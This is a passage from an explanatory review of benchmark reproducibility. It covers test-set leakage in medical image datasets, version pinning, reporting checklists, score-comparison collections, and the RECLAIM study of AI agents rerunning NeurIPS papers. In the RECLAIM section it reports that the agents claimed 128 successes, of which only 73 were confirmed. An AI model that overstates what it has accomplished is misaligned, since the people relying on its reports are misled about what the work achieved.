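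In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) checked public collections of brain scans for test images that also appear in the training set. In one collection, 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte identical to a training image. Exact hashes find only copies of this kind. In another collection, they compared pixels and found that 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-copy in the training set, such as the same scan saved in a different size. Neither method can detect that two different images come from the same patient. Using patient numbers recovered from an earlier release, they found that 95.5% of the test images they could trace shared a patient with the training set.

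A looser kind of hash, which gives similar codes to similar images, wrongly flagged 93% of the test images as duplicates in a collection of chest X-rays that contained none. The hash gave all the X-rays similar codes because they look alike.

A reviewer who finds an overlap still doesn't know how much it changed the score. Removing the 460 near-duplicates from the test set changed the accuracy of nine kinds of network by only 0.009 on average, so the published scores should not be reduced by 28.8%. The benchmark is still unsound, because the shared patients remain.

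Hashes of very short items can also reveal the text, a problem that releasing one hash per document avoids. Anyone can hash every word in a dictionary and look for matches, so releasing a hash for each word of a licensed corpus would amount to publishing the corpus.

**Scripts with fixed versions.** A script can give different output when the software it depends on changes. Many teams package that software in a container, a file that holds a program together with everything it needs to run, and label it with a version name called a tag. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that these names can be reused, so the same tag may later refer to a different container. A digest, which is a hash of the container's contents, does not have this problem, but none of the eight agent benchmarks they examined gave one.

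Amazon's *Rufus-Air* report comes closer. Its authors fixed their training software in a container and list the exact version of each component.

**Training data.** Most of the 22 relation-extraction papers in the 2020 review don't make clear whether the final model was trained on the development set. One sentence in each paper would have settled this, and no licence prevents authors from including it. Readers have to take such a statement on trust unless the authors also publish the training script.

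*Rufus-Air*, a paper on a large language model, lists the 17 public datasets used in the first stage of training, with the licence and origin of each. The team also searched these nine million examples for benchmark questions and removed 4,187 as a precaution. The search needed human judgement. It flagged 11,874 examples as possible matches with SWE-bench Verified, but the team kept them because they all contained the standard testing code of a single task. The team acknowledges that its filters cannot rule out every leak. It also cannot search the data that another developer used to train its starting model.

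Releasing a model's answers to each item is the most informative kind of release, because readers can rescore them. Berriche and colleagues kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the program that extracts the final answer from each output. One model's score changed by 79.7 points, though the median change was 1.3 points. Such large faults are therefore rare, but nobody could detect them from the score alone.

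In the official HELM results, Pythia, a family of older open models, scored zero on one reasoning test because its answers were empty. In the repeated runs, the same models produced answers and got some right. A reader of the official results would have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

Each answer needs an identifier here as well. In the X-ray study, the original analysis removed missing answers separately for each model, then matched the remaining answers by their position in the list. After the first gap, it compared one model's answer about one finding with another model's answer about the next. Kozłowski instead matched the answers by patient study and finding. This raised the study's main test statistic, Cochran's Q, from 154.73 to 182.29. Cochran's Q measures how unequal the systems' success rates are.

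Kozłowski could not publish these answers because the X-rays come from a restricted-access collection of hospital records. The release contains total counts, the code, and tests that run on invented cases. Outsiders can confirm that the statistical program works, but they cannot recompute the study's results, so they must rely on the author for the most important numbers. This is a reasonable compromise for patient data.

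### Checking a release by program

Readers can run some of these checks automatically. For HuggingBench, Podstawski wrote 219 tests that cover all 40 files released for its recommendation task, in which a system predicts which models and datasets a user will like. The tests run in 87 seconds on an ordinary processor and confirm, for example, that no user's choice appears in both the training and test sets and that the proportions match the published split.

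The split passed every test, but some of the files had mismatched item numbers. Some recommendation methods use a graph of facts about the items, such as which model derives from which, as well as the list of user choices. They assume that each item has the same number in both. In three of the four graphs, the numbers almost never matched. The language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, for example, is number 17,166 in the list but 366,541 in the graph, so the methods attached to it a fact about an unrelated demonstration app.

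Each set of files passed 34 tests on its own, because every number was unique and within the permitted range. Only comparing the names across files exposed the error. When Podstawski corrected it, every method that uses the graphs improved in all three training runs, in one case by 73%, and ten of 27 comparisons between graph setups reversed. The researchers who built the benchmark had drawn conclusions about which graphs help while most methods were reading facts about the wrong items.

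These tests find only the problems their author thought to test for, and someone has to write them for each benchmark, but anyone who downloads the files can then use them. They would be especially useful for licensed corpora, since the distributor can supply the tests and each licence holder can run them on a private copy.

### What authors are asked to report, and what they supply

Several fields have reporting checklists. The one for artificial intelligence in medical imaging, updated in 2024, covers data selection, preprocessing, the division into training and test sets, missing data and software, which is most of what a reader needs to compare two scores. Kozłowski notes, however, that listing components does not prove that the program used them. An author who believed that the X-ray study had compared prompts A and B would have reported that comparison on the checklist.

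The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist concentrates on training. According to Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, it covers random seeds, the settings a team tried and the team's hardware, but only part of what happens when an agent is tested.

Compliance is patchy wherever researchers have measured it. In the survey of event-extraction papers, 63% of the papers did not specify their preprocessing. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, which use tools over many steps, and four are older sets of questions or programming exercises. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of up to five kinds of information, and the table shows the averages.

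| Information | Agent benchmarks (8) | Older benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, items and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Software around the model | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost of the run | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average of the papers' scores | 0.38 | 0.66 |

A single auditor did the scoring in one pass. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi admit that a second auditor might reasonably change two or three of the scores. Changing three of the 40 agent scores by half a point would move the average by less than 0.04, so the gap between the two groups would remain. They suggest that the agent papers did worse partly because they had to describe the software around the model, but leaving out the row for that software would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36. Leaving out the cost of the run would change the averages more,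 to 0.47 and 0.71.

The small sample is a more serious limit. Twelve famous papers do not represent the literature. These papers introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that report scores on them may disclose more or less. For two of the twelve, the auditor had only the abstract and the code repository. A low score also doesn't mean that the developers ran a bad experiment. Every zero was given for an omission, and the auditor found no false statement in any of the papers.

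*Every Eval Ever* gives a broader picture because its contributors collect published results from many sources in a common format. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the metric. The metric details matter because, for Llama-2-7B on one standard text, the same prediction error gives a perplexity of 5.47 when averaged over tokens and 8.79 when averaged over words. An optional second file holds the answer to each item.

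By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that had arrived in 31 formats. Averaged over the formats, only 23% of results included the temperature, and 27% included the company or software that ran the model. If each result counts equally, only about 2% included the company or software, because the largest sources leave it out.

The format requires very little, so contributors can enter old results that lack most of these details, but a valid record may therefore lack what a reader needs for a comparison. If two sources disagree about a score, the collection keeps both. The designers took their open, step-by-step way of working from Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file describes a dataset as its publisher released it, while a record in *Every Eval Ever* describes one test run. A reader needs both,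 because a description of the dataset will not show that a team dropped some of the items.

Authors can also refuse to use scores reported without a benchmark version. *Rufus-Air* copied only scores with a matching version, even when the scores came from a model's own developer. The developer of Mistral-Small-4 had reported 63.6 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, without saying which period the problems came from. *Rufus-Air* instead used 57.9, a score from another group that did state the period.

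Even this careful rule did not produce a fully matched row. The score for Mistral-Small-4 covers problems from February to May 2025, while the one for Ring-flash-2.0 starts in August 2024. The paper counts both as version 6, but readers can see the mismatch because it gives the dates. The paper also reports that the owner of another benchmark, Multi-challenge, changed its judge and 54 of its questions in February 2026 without changing the name. It cites two scores for GPT-OSS-120B, 45.3 on the owner's revised leaderboard and 58.3 in another company's report.

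### Can an AI agent rerun the paper?

Reviewers seldom have time to rerun an experiment, but AI agents might be able to do it. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose one result from each paper in advance, and agents had to reproduce it from the paper and any materials released with it, within a fixed budget of computing time. Because the agents' reports were unreliable, a separate language model checked the logs and files. It confirmed 73 of the 128 successes the agents claimed.

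To choose the papers, Salunkhe and colleagues had an AI system classify 687 papers by what their authors had released. People checked only the papers that went on to the final selection.

| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 27% (9 of 33) |
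| No code | 13% | 15% (5 of 33) |

In the remaining papers, the data were unavailable or there was no experiment to repeat. The same agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was best when the code was available, succeeding on 14 of 34 papers, but it succeeded on only 4 of 33 without code. That drop is too large to plausibly be chance, but the drop from 14 to 9 is not. Papers with and without code may also differ in other ways, so the missing code need not explain the whole drop. In 58 of the 73 successful runs, the agent used the authors' own program.

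These rates probably underestimate what agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models once on each paper and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Agents often gave up early, and failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average. A failure also doesn't show the paper was wrong. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a different number, and no person repeated those experiments to find out why. Edward Raff (2019), whom Salunkhe and colleagues cite, reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using their authors' code.

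Reproducing a score does not show that it is comparable with others. An agent that ran the code of Sanh and colleagues would have got their F1 of 60.5 and reported success, because the filter and the lenient metric are part of that code. To find the problem, the agent would have to compare the code with the paper's description and with the usual practice on ACE 2005. The RECLAIM runs did find some mismatches of this kind. For seven of the 100 papers, a setting in the released configuration or model description differed from the one in the paper.

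### What it costs authors

Reporting counts and writing a sentence about the training data takes minutes, because the team already has the information. Recording the details of each run automatically also takes little work. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi added this to two open-source agent programs with about 30 lines of code each, so that every run writes a file with the benchmark version, the number of items, the settings and the cost. They argue that this would improve disclosure more than stricter reviewing, since reviewers can't easily notice missing details. Teams can also use the file months later to see how they got a result.

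Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi put the cost of running a large agent benchmark in full at thousands of dollars per model, so teams have good reason to test on a subset. They object only when a team doesn't disclose this. If a team publishes its model's answers to each item, other teams can reuse them instead of paying to run the model again. *Every Eval Ever* estimates that repeating the runs in its collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent benchmarks. Having an agent repeat a RECLAIM paper cost $12.21 on average, or $66 for each confirmed success.

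Code also needs upkeep, as Gorman and Bedrick found with the three taggers they could not run. To rerun one HuggingBench method, Podstawski had to replace a function that was no longer in a standard software library. In RECLAIM, some runs failed because the authors' software was not available for the cluster's type of processor. Others can avoid these problems if a team publishes its preprocessed data, or word positions as TextEE does.

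Authors also risk losing their results. Kozłowski withdrew every claim in the X-ray study about which model or prompt was better. After the manuscript was corrected, the public archive still contained old tables, figures and model names, and several versions prepared for journals repeated them. A reviewer who downloaded the archive then would have checked the paper against numbers its author had already dropped.
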